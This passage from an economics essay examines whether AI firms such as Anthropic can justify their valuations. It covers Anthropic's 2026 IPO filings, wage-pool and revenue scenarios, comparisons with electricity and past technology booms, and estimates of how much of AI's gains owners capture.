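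All of these figures include pay for tasks a model can't do. The third row, for example, includes a nurse's whole salary, although much of the job is physical. If models can do only half the work in these occupations, the pool is half as large.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million at the end of 2024 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in about $68 billion a year, less than 0.2% of $40 trillion. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the 500 largest American companies by revenue pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter.

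The amended registration statement of November 2 included the first full results for that quarter:

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| That spending as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
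| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, the first in which it added less revenue than in the quarter before. Sacra reports that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Computing costs took a larger share of revenue, mainly because Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

The company prefers an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the shares it gives to employees and some charitable donations. This margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The donations may not recur on the same scale, but paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, who then own less of the company.

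Anthropic, with $33 billion of revenue, reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, almost all of it an accounting effect. Investors held notes and other securities whose value rose with Anthropic's own, and the company had to record the increase as a loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it spent on them.

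Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense, so its revenue figures include money that these three companies keep.

The greater risk is Anthropic's spending commitments. The amendment disclosed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with roughly half due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Press coverage of the October filing gave lower totals, from $637 billion to roughly $800 billion. The amendment's figure includes short-term commitments, leases that haven't begun and contracts signed after September, which probably explains much of the difference.

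About $70 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it could pay. But 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and it had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If customers used less, most of the computing bills would stay the same, as interest did for railways that had borrowed to build. Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

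### The November listing

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion, more than any company had raised in a first share sale. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The newspaper valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2.01 trillion soon after trading opened, and about $1.75 trillion at the close. Each of these values implies about 18 billion shares.

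A lower first-day value of about $1.28 trillion also circulated. At the closing price, it implies 13.2 billion shares, 27% fewer than the higher value implies. Some analysts count only the shares a company has issued, while others add those it owes to employees and others. FutureSearch's *What will Anthropic's market capitalization be…*, a forecast made before the listing, estimates that this choice changes the value by only 5–10%, which would not explain the whole gap.

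The lower value may leave out a class of shares. Anthropic's Class A shares trade on NASDAQ, while its Class N shares have no votes and belong mainly to business partners. Both have the same right to the company's profits, so a valuation should include both. This explanation is a guess, but 18.0 billion shares is the better count because it fits all three of the newspaper's values, so $1.75 trillion is the better figure for the first day. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At the same count, the company was then worth about $2.2 trillion.

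Anthropic's first-day value was about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue and 50 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. In October 1999, the bank Morgan Stanley tracked 199 internet companies with a combined value of $450 billion and sales of $21 billion, a ratio of 21. Anthropic was therefore more expensive relative to sales, though it was growing faster than most companies ever do.

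Cape Fear Advisors estimated that about 70% of Anthropic's first-day value depended on revenue it didn't yet have. In October, Alphabet traded at 8.4 times yearly revenue and Meta at 6.7 times. At those ratios, Anthropic's existing revenue would have been worth roughly $450–570 billion. The same method gives about 60% for Facebook when it listed in 2012 and close to zero for Amazon in 1997.

### What revenue would justify the price?

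In August, when Anthropic was rumoured to be valued at $2 trillion, Damodaran used a reverse valuation to work out how much growth investors were paying for. He assumed a 10% cost of capital and a 30% after-tax margin.

He also did the exercise for all AI companies together, which he valued at $5 trillion with a margin of 20%. If investors again require 10%, the results are:

| Trillions of dollars | Anthropic, 10 years | Anthropic, 15 years | All AI companies, 10 years | All AI companies, 15 years |
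|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Value needed at the end | 5.2 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
| Yearly revenue needed | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | over 8 |
| Yearly profit | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.0 | over 1.6 |
| Earnings multiple | 14 | 14 | 13 | about 13 |
| Revenue as a share of $30 trillion | 4% | 7% | 17% | 27% |
| Revenue as a share of $40 trillion | 3% | 5% | 13% | 20% |

A multiple of 14 times profit is modest. At a 10% cost of capital, it suits a mature company whose profits grow by about 3% a year without reinvestment. In 2026, investors paid 21 times profit for utilities.

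A buyer who paid $2 trillion for Anthropic needed the company to collect only about 4%, or $1.2 trillion, of a $30 trillion pool of wages earned by the world's knowledge workers. If total wages rise by 4% a year, the pool will reach $44 trillion in ten years, and $1.2 trillion will be under 3% of it. The price already allowed for almost all of the pool going to others, so the gap between Anthropic's value and its claimed market is not evidence that the shares were either too expensive or cheap.

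If Anthropic kept only 15% of its revenue as profit, it would need $2.4 trillion in revenue a year, or 8% of the pool. It would also need more revenue if it had to sell new shares to pay for computing, because early investors would own a smaller part of the company. A 20% increase in the number of shares would raise the required revenue from $1.2 trillion to about $1.4 trillion. For the industry as a whole, the slides don't specify whether the 20% margin is before or after tax. If it is before tax and the tax rate is 25%, yearly profit after tax would be $750 billion and the implied multiple would be about 17.

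Anthropic's sales would have to grow about 33% a year to rise from the third quarter's rate to $1.2 trillion a year in ten years. Nolan cites a reported target of close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade. If Anthropic reaches that in 2030, its sales would then have to grow sixfold in about six years.

An investor's return on Anthropic depends heavily on how fast the company grows in the next year. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors estimated next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and at $193 billion or more if growth returns to its earlier pace. It then assumed that revenue would grow for ten years at Alphabet's best ten-year rate. Although the wage pool is the same size in both cases, someone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2–5% a year in the slow case and 11–14% in the fast one, compared with the roughly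 5% that US government bonds paid at the time.

### How much work would AI have to do?

A revenue of 4% of the wage pool doesn't mean that AI does 4% of the work, because customers would expect to pay less for a machine than for a person. If Anthropic charges a fifth of the old wage, its $1.2 trillion of revenue has to come from work that used to cost $6 trillion. The amount of work rises quickly as the price falls:

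| Price, as a share of the old wage | Work Anthropic must take over | Share of $30 trillion | Work all AI companies must take over | Share of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2 trillion | 7% | $8.3 trillion | 28% |
| 20% | $6 trillion | 20% | $25 trillion | 83% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 40% | $50 trillion | 167% |

Reaching these figures would be difficult but possible for a single company, whereas the size of the wage pool limits what the whole industry can earn. If AI companies charged a tenth of the old wage, taking over every task in a $30 trillion pool would earn them only $3 trillion a year, less than the $5 trillion they need. The claim that investors have assumed only a small share of the pool therefore holds much better for Anthropic than for AI companies as a group.

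The industry's position may be easier than the table suggests. Ten years of wage growth would bring the 83% down to 56%. Customers would also order work that nobody could afford at the old price, as they did with electric power, adding revenue without replacing anyone. Finally, adding up AI companies' revenue counts some money twice. When a customer pays for a programming tool and the tool's maker pays Anthropic for the model inside it, both payments count as revenue.

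Damodaran, who did the calculation, calls total addressable market (TAM) figures a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and the $22 trillion claimed for xAI "more hallucination than estimate". His method starts from the share price, so he doesn't have to estimate the size of the market.

But investors have to decide that before judging whether $1.2 trillion is plausible. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, puts spending on enterprise software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. If companies paid for AI only out of their software budgets, Anthropic would need about four fifths of today's total. The same revenue looks small next to the wage pool. This is why an inflated TAM is still useful to a seller even if nobody expects the company to win most of it.

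Damodaran also doubts that AI companies could take over a large part of the wage pool without government intervention. They would earn the most in scenarios where many well-paid people lose their jobs, and he expects governments to respond with rules that preserve jobs, requirements that employers keep paying laid-off workers, and perhaps special taxes on AI income. Such measures would make AI more expensive to use or less profitable to sell, and they become more likely as AI companies take over more of the work. Estimates that multiply the wage pool by a market share don't account for these measures.

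### PIMCO's estimate of the shift from wages to capital

The investment firm PIMCO used 2025 data to ask how far income would have to shift from workers to owners. Its calculation starts from computers instead of share prices:

1. AI companies spend $200 billion on servers at $350,000 each, which buys about 570,000 of them.
2. Each server produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and is busy half the time. At typical usage, which works out at about 10,000 tokens a day for each person, this is enough for 4.9 billion users.
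3. If each user brings in $20 a month, the industry earns about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4% of American GDP.
4. If all of that came from replacing workers, labour's share of American national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points.

The last comparable fall was 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when many American manufacturers moved production to China. PIMCO concludes that investors must also expect AI to produce new ideas and products, and expect AI companies to capture some of the value these create.

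(The $1.2 trillion matches Damodaran's figure for Anthropic only by coincidence, since PIMCO's covers the whole industry.)

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. PIMCO gives a range of 2 to 8 billion users for the same spending, which at $20 a month means annual revenue of about $0.5 trillion to $1.9 trillion. The calculation also compares worldwide revenue with American income, although the United States has only 340 million people. If much of that revenue came from abroad, the shift in the United States would be smaller.

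Other simplifications make the estimated 4-point fall in labour's share too low. PIMCO in effect assumes that employers pay AI companies exactly what they save on wages, which would give employers no reason to switch. If AI costs a fifth of the wages it replaces, AI revenue of $1.2 trillion would mean a $6 trillion cut in wages. The remaining $4.8 trillion would go to employers as profit or to their customers as lower prices. Labour's share could then fall by much more than 4 points unless the displaced workers found other jobs.

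The effect on workers also depends on whether AI shifts existing income to owners or creates new income. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. If 4 shifts from workers to owners, workers receive 56 and their share falls by 4 percentage points. If AI instead creates 4 of new income and all of it goes to owners, workers still receive 60, now out of 104, so their share falls by 2.3 points even though their total pay is unchanged.

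Damodaran's figure of $5 trillion in revenue for the whole industry would equal about 4% of today's world GDP. By comparison, the International Labour Organization found that labour's share of world income fell by only about 1.6 points in the two decades to 2024. But at Damodaran's margin, AI companies would keep just $1 trillion of that revenue as profit. The rest would pay for chips, power stations, buildings and staff, and some of it would become other people's wages.

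## Whether the record of electricity carries over to AI

A power company's value stays close to what its plant cost because a state commission sets its prices and the plant goes on earning for decades. Neither is true of AI companies, so their owners could keep a much larger share of the gain than utility investors do, or a smaller one.

### Prices without a commission

Most American households get electricity through one company's power lines, and that company needs permission to raise its price. An AI company can charge whatever customers will pay. If it halves the cost of running its model, it can keep the saving until rivals match it, whereas a utility would lose the saving at its next price review.

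But commissions also protect investors. They keep rivals out, and under the *Hope* decision a utility that earns too little has a strong case for higher prices. American power companies earn above-normal profits that are modest but fairly dependable. The fibre carriers of the 1990s had no such protection, and many went bankrupt. Without a commission, AI companies could do much better than utilities or much worse.

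### Cheap rivals some months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computers can then run the model and sell access to it. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones and much cheaper, so a leading company can charge more only to the extent that its model is better.

That difference can still be worth a lot. Suppose a task costs $100 when an employee does it. An open-weight model costs $2 and gets the task right 70% of the time, while the leading model gets it right 90% of the time. The highest price the leader can charge depends on what a mistake costs:

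| | A mistake costs $20 | A mistake costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, including mistakes | $8 | $62 |
| Leading model's mistakes | $2 | $20 |
| Highest price for the leading model | $6 | $42 |
| Customer's saving on the $100 task | $92 | $38 |

When mistakes cost little, the leader gets $6 and the customer saves $92. The leader gets more than the customer when mistakes are expensive. In both cases, the leader's price falls to $2 once the open-weight model catches up.

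Nordhaus's formula gives a sense of how much a short lead is worth. Suppose a company keeps half of the gain from a new model at first, and its share then halves every six months, which is a decay rate of 139% a year. With his discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, its share of the whole gain is:

50% × (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (0.10 + 1.39 − 0.03) = 2.4%

This is close to his 2.2% average, although the company starts with a far larger share. Each successive better model would create new gains, but the company would keep the same small part of them.

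The leaders would keep more if open-weight models fell further behind. Training a model is expensive, and a company that gives one away needs another source of income to pay for the next. If such companies ran out of money or stopped publishing their weights, the $2 alternative would gradually become obsolete.

### Switching costs

Consumers can switch AI tools quickly, and many use several. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) and found that they used an average of 2.6 products each. About 81% used ChatGPT, 55% Google's Gemini and 19% Claude. The value people placed on AI didn't differ significantly by which product they used, which suggests that most users would accept a substitute.

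Businesses may find it harder to leave an AI supplier. If a company pays $1 million a year for a model, switching to an equally good one might cost $300,000 in rewritten instructions, testing and training. If the company plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $100,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save the company money. An AI agent that has worked with a company's files for years might be even harder to replace. But AI agents can also do some of the work of switching, which would make it cheaper.

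Early leads in software have disappeared before. In *人工智能70年*, 张 cites Deutsche Bank strategist Adrian Cox, who points out that Microsoft's Internet Explorer beat Netscape and then lost to Google's Chrome. Cox also notes that the methods behind AI have changed several times since 1956, and that something else may replace large language models.

### Chips that age in years

A power station can run for decades, but the chips in a data centre lose most of their value within years as better ones appear. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of a typical campus's cost. The rest is mostly buildings and power infrastructure.

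If the buildings last 30 years and investors need 8%, the campus has to earn these amounts every year, on top of electricity and staff, to repay its cost:

| Life of the computing equipment | Yearly sum needed |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.8 billion |
| 5 years | $8.1 billion |
| 8 years | $6.0 billion |
| 30 years, like the buildings | $3.6 billion |

The economist Storm argues that AI chips risk becoming economically obsolete within two or three years. That may be too pessimistic, because a chip too slow for the newest models can still run smaller ones. Even if the chips last five years, the data center campus needs more than twice the yearly income it would need if its equipment lasted as long as its buildings. The extra income goes to chip makers to pay for the chips, so it doesn't raise the owners' return. A company with two-year-old chips must also compete with rivals whose newer chips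 do the same work for less.

The short lives of AI chips help owners in one way, because a glut can't last as long as it did with fibre. Surplus chips soon lose their value, and if nobody replaces them, the excess capacity disappears and prices can recover.

Who bears the loss depends on who paid for the equipment. Capital expenditure by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than these companies' operations bring in. They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders, who risk a tenant leaving or used chips selling for little. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with this spending.

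### Sellers that use their own models

An AI company can use its model to help build the next one, whereas a power company can't use its electricity to design a better turbine. The AI company can also use its model to produce finished work. Both uses could raise its share of the gains from AI.

Suppose an AI company sells an accounting firm $20 of access to its model, and the firm uses the model for a job it bills at $1,000. The AI company could do the whole job itself and charge $600. But it would then have to find clients, pay for mistakes and compete with its own customers, who might switch to another model. Other AI companies could also enter accounting, and if their models were about as good, the price would fall towards cost. Selling finished work therefore helps most when a company already has a large lead.

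Using models for research could create such a lead. If models double in usefulness every year, a model six months ahead of its rival is 41% more useful. If AI speeds up research so that models double in usefulness every six months, the same lead makes it twice as useful. A company could also keep its best model for its own researchers, though it would give up the revenue from selling it.

But rivals can also use AI in their research, including models they buy from the leader. If that shortens their delay from six months to three, the leader's model is again only 41% better. The use of AI to speed up AI research could raise the capture share more than any other difference from electricity, but there is little evidence yet on whether faster research helps leaders or followers more.

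### When cheaper AI brings in more revenue

Falling prices need not reduce revenue, because customers buy more. Revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut of 50% leaves revenue unchanged if use doubles, and a cut of 90% requires ten times as much use. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant:

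New revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

For a price cut of 90%, this gives:

| Elasticity | Use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

When prices fall, revenue rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that demand grows proportionally more than the price falls. Cox expects cheaper AI to increase demand, but at an elasticity of 0.5, demand can grow a great deal while sellers lose two thirds of their revenue.

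Electricity's history is weaker evidence than it seems that lower prices raise revenue. Between 1907 and 1929 its price fell by 60% after inflation, and the industry's revenue grew about sixfold. But population and incomes also grew, and new appliances became available. If Americans in 1929 would have bought half as much electricity at the old price, the price cut only doubled use, which implies an elasticity of about 0.75. Revenue would then have been 20% lower than without the cut, and the sixfold growth would have come entirely from other changes.

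AI companies are in a similar position. Anthropic's price cuts cost it about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. At the old prices, revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so customers' use grew by roughly half in three months. The cuts probably caused little of that growth, since they lowered the average price by only about 3%.

The reason for a price cut also affects profit. If cheaper chips halve both the price and the cost of an answer, the seller keeps the same percentage margin, but the margin shrinks if a rival forces the price down while the cost stays the same. Anthropic already spends more than half of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so it has less room for cuts forced by rivals than a search engine or social network would have.

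### Work that AI can't do

Cheaper AI may also shift spending towards the work that people still have to do. Suppose customers spend $100 on new houses, half on design, which AI can do, and half on construction, which it can't. If AI cuts the price of design by 90%, each house costs 45% less, so the same $100 buys 82% more houses if enough people move into construction. Customers then spend about $91 on construction and $9 on design, even though AI does all the design and there is far more of it.

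Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied why live music grew expensive compared with manufactured goods. In this example, customers can't get more than twice as many houses for their $100, however cheap design becomes, because at that point construction takes up the whole budget.

The result depends on how easily customers can replace one kind of work with another. Houses need design and construction in fixed proportions. If customers could instead use better designs to do without some construction, design's share would fall less, for instance to 24%. If the two were close substitutes, AI's share could rise to 90% or more.

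As AI makes some tasks cheaper, spending shifts to nurses, builders and others whose work is still scarce. A wage pool measured at today's pay ignores this shift. Spending on electricity has likewise stayed near 2% of GDP since 1929, although Americans use far more of it. AI differs in that the list of tasks it can do keeps growing. If it could also do construction, through robots, it would compete for the $91.

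### What users gain so far

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson first estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison with about $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. They have since repeated the survey with colleagues:

| | 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
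|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 82 million | 99 million | 115 million | more than in March |
| Average value per user, a month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 | slightly less than in March |
| User gain, a year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The July 2026 figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which reports that the growth since March came from an increase in users. The 2024 figure is probably too high, because it appears to apply the $98 from the July 2025 survey to the number of users in late 2024. A small survey in December 2024 had found that the median user wanted only $0.52 to give up AI for a month.

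The method is the one economists used for Facebook. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value. Unlike in the Facebook experiment, nobody had to go through with the choice.

The average also depends heavily on a few enthusiasts. In March 2026 the median user wanted about $11, less than a tenth of the average. About 12% turned down even $500. If each of them is counted as wanting $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be higher, because some of them may have wanted thousands of dollars, or lower, because the offer was imaginary and they gave up no real money by refusing it.

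Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the gain to American users with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, and call the result consistent with Nordhaus. Using the July 2025 estimate of the gain, revenue was about 11% of the two combined. That 11% is not a capture share in Nordhaus's sense, because he counted only above-normal profit and most of the revenue went on costs. It also combines worldwide revenue with a gain measured only for Americans.

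For the argument about wages, the survey's larger weakness is that it asks only individuals what AI is worth to them. It leaves out an employer who saves $80,000 a year because a model does a clerk's work, and nobody has a comparable estimate of employers' gains.

### Studies of past booms

Several studies published in 2026 each compare AI with many earlier booms. They mostly cover investment and share prices, so they help in judging the risk of buying AI shares now but are less useful on capture share.

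Deutsche Bank looked at 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors. According to 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), the bank found that AI-related shares make up about 30% of the value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37% in 2025. Only railways have had a greater weight, at almost 80%.

The bank also tested five signs that a boom in shares may be near its peak. AI meets three of them:

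- the leading shares have doubled in two years
- they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50%
- share prices compared with ten years of average profits are more than 1.5 times their own 20-year average

In earlier booms that showed three signs, shares fell by a median of 67% from peak to trough. The bank doesn't expect an immediate crash, because past shake-outs usually needed a recession or a shortage of finance. *Achtung* (Werther, 2026) also lists growing market concentration as a warning, but that is hard to reconcile with the fall from 37% to 30%.

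These 19 cases are general-purpose technologies, meaning many industries ended up using them. Choosing cases this way leaves out technologies that attracted investors and then failed, so it probably makes the long-term results look better than an investor could have expected at the time. It also leaves few cases with exactly three signs, so their median is not very reliable.

William Gildea started from a much wider list of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, such as British bicycle factories in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that about three in four ended in a bust, in which shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Another study, cited in *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, found that 37 of 51 innovations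 led to bubbles, a similar proportion.

Gildea's wider list reduces the bias towards successful technologies, but his result still applies only to technologies that had a boom. His 200 cases leave out any technology that needed new factories but grew steadily without a boom. The 58% is also the median for the busts alone, so an investor who bought into all 200 booms would have done better.

AI resembles the past busts in two ways, according to Warren and Gildea. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for construction. AI differs in that customers have arrived before the data centres. By their estimate, AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. But revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two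 years. Revenue would then be 2.7 times today's level, which implies that yearly costs will be almost four times today's.

Van Nieuwerburgh's paper for a Brookings Institution conference compares the size of AI investment with the main American infrastructure booms: canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. He projects AI spending of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year, and concludes that this will be larger relative to the economy than any of the earlier booms. He expects companies to finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 at $41 billion per gigawatt, which accounts for about $7.5 trillion. The rest is mainly early spending on later projects.

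The estimate depends on how much companies actually build. Columbia Business School has reported the same economist's figure of 2.8% of GDP, and Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, gives 3.22%, compared with 2.24% for railways. These are all averages over several years. In their peak years, British and American railway construction each took a larger share of GDP than any of these figures, so AI's lead over railways depends partly on which years are averaged. Much of the AI spending will also go on equipment that companies must soon replace, while the railways' earthworks and bridges lasted for generations.

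A fall in share prices is different from a low capture share. The company in the invented case at the start was worth 300. If investors had bid its value up to 900, a crash back to 300 would have cost them two thirds of their money, but the owners' share of the gain would have been 4.8% before and after. A company can also keep half of the gain and still be a bad investment for people who expected it to keep all of it.

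A bust also doesn't have to ruin patient investors. According to UBS, technology shares have returned 14.1% a year over the last 29 years, compared with 10% for the American market. At those rates, a dollar grew to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market. Even someone who bought the sector in March 2000, just before the crash, would now be ahead of the market. But the companies in the sector changed over time, and some joined after the crash, so people who put all their money into the leaders of 2000 may have done much worse.

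### Three scenarios on one wage pool

The effect of capture share is easiest to see with everything else held constant. If AI took over a fifth of the work in a wage pool of $30 trillion a year, it would be doing work that used to cost $6 trillion a year. AI is far from that level today. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that it supports 1–7% of American working hours, and supporting work is less than replacing it.

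Suppose that running the models costs a tenth of the old wages, or $600 billion a year, including electricity, staff and the replacement of worn-out or obsolete chips. Owners and users then have a gain of $5.4 trillion a year to divide. The AI companies and the owners of their data centres have put in $2 trillion of capital. As in Nordhaus's model, investors need a 10% return and the gain grows by 3% a year. Ignoring tax, the value to shareholders and lenders together is:

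Enterprise value = capital + above-normal profit ÷ (10% − 3%)

In the utility scenario, owners earn 1.9 percentage points more than investors require, as American power companies do. In the Nordhaus scenario, owners keep 2.2% of the gain as above-normal profit, on average over time. The platform scenario uses two rough estimates of the share of the combined gain that Facebook's owners kept: 8.5%, or 27% if users gained much less than they claimed. Both Facebook estimates include the normal return.

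| | Utilities | Nordhaus's average | Platform, lower estimate | Platform, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $238 billion | $319 billion | $459 billion | $1,458 billion |
| Above-normal profit | $38 billion | $119 billion | $259 billion | $1,258 billion |
| Owners' share of the gain, with normal return | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 27% |
| Price, as a share of the old wage | 14% | 15% | 18% | 34% |
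| Enterprise value | $2.5 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $5.7 trillion | $20 trillion |

AI does the same work in every column, yet the highest value is eight times the lowest. The difference comes from assumptions about how far above cost AI companies can keep their prices once rivals have similar models. The industry is worth $20 trillion even if AI companies charge only 34% of the old wage, which saves customers two thirds of their costs.

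The amount of capital needed can change how the scenarios rank. If the same work needed $5 trillion of capital instead of $2 trillion, and running costs didn't change, investors would require $500 billion a year. Under the lower platform estimate, they would receive only $459 billion, so the industry would be worth about $4.4 trillion, less than it cost to build. In the utility scenario, it would be worth $6.4 trillion, because a regulator would let prices rise to cover the extra capital. Facebook's owners could do well with 8.5% of the gain because their business needed relatively little physical capital, but Van Nieuwerburgh's projection suggests that AI will need a great deal.

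These values also apply only once AI has taken over a fifth of the work. By Damodaran's calculation, AI companies together must be worth about $13 trillion in ten years to give investors 10% a year. If AI has taken over a fifth of the work by then, only the higher platform estimate reaches that figure. If AI has taken over half, and costs and capital grow in proportion, every value is two and a half times as large. The lower platform estimate then gives about $14 trillion, but Nordhaus's average gives only about $9 trillion.
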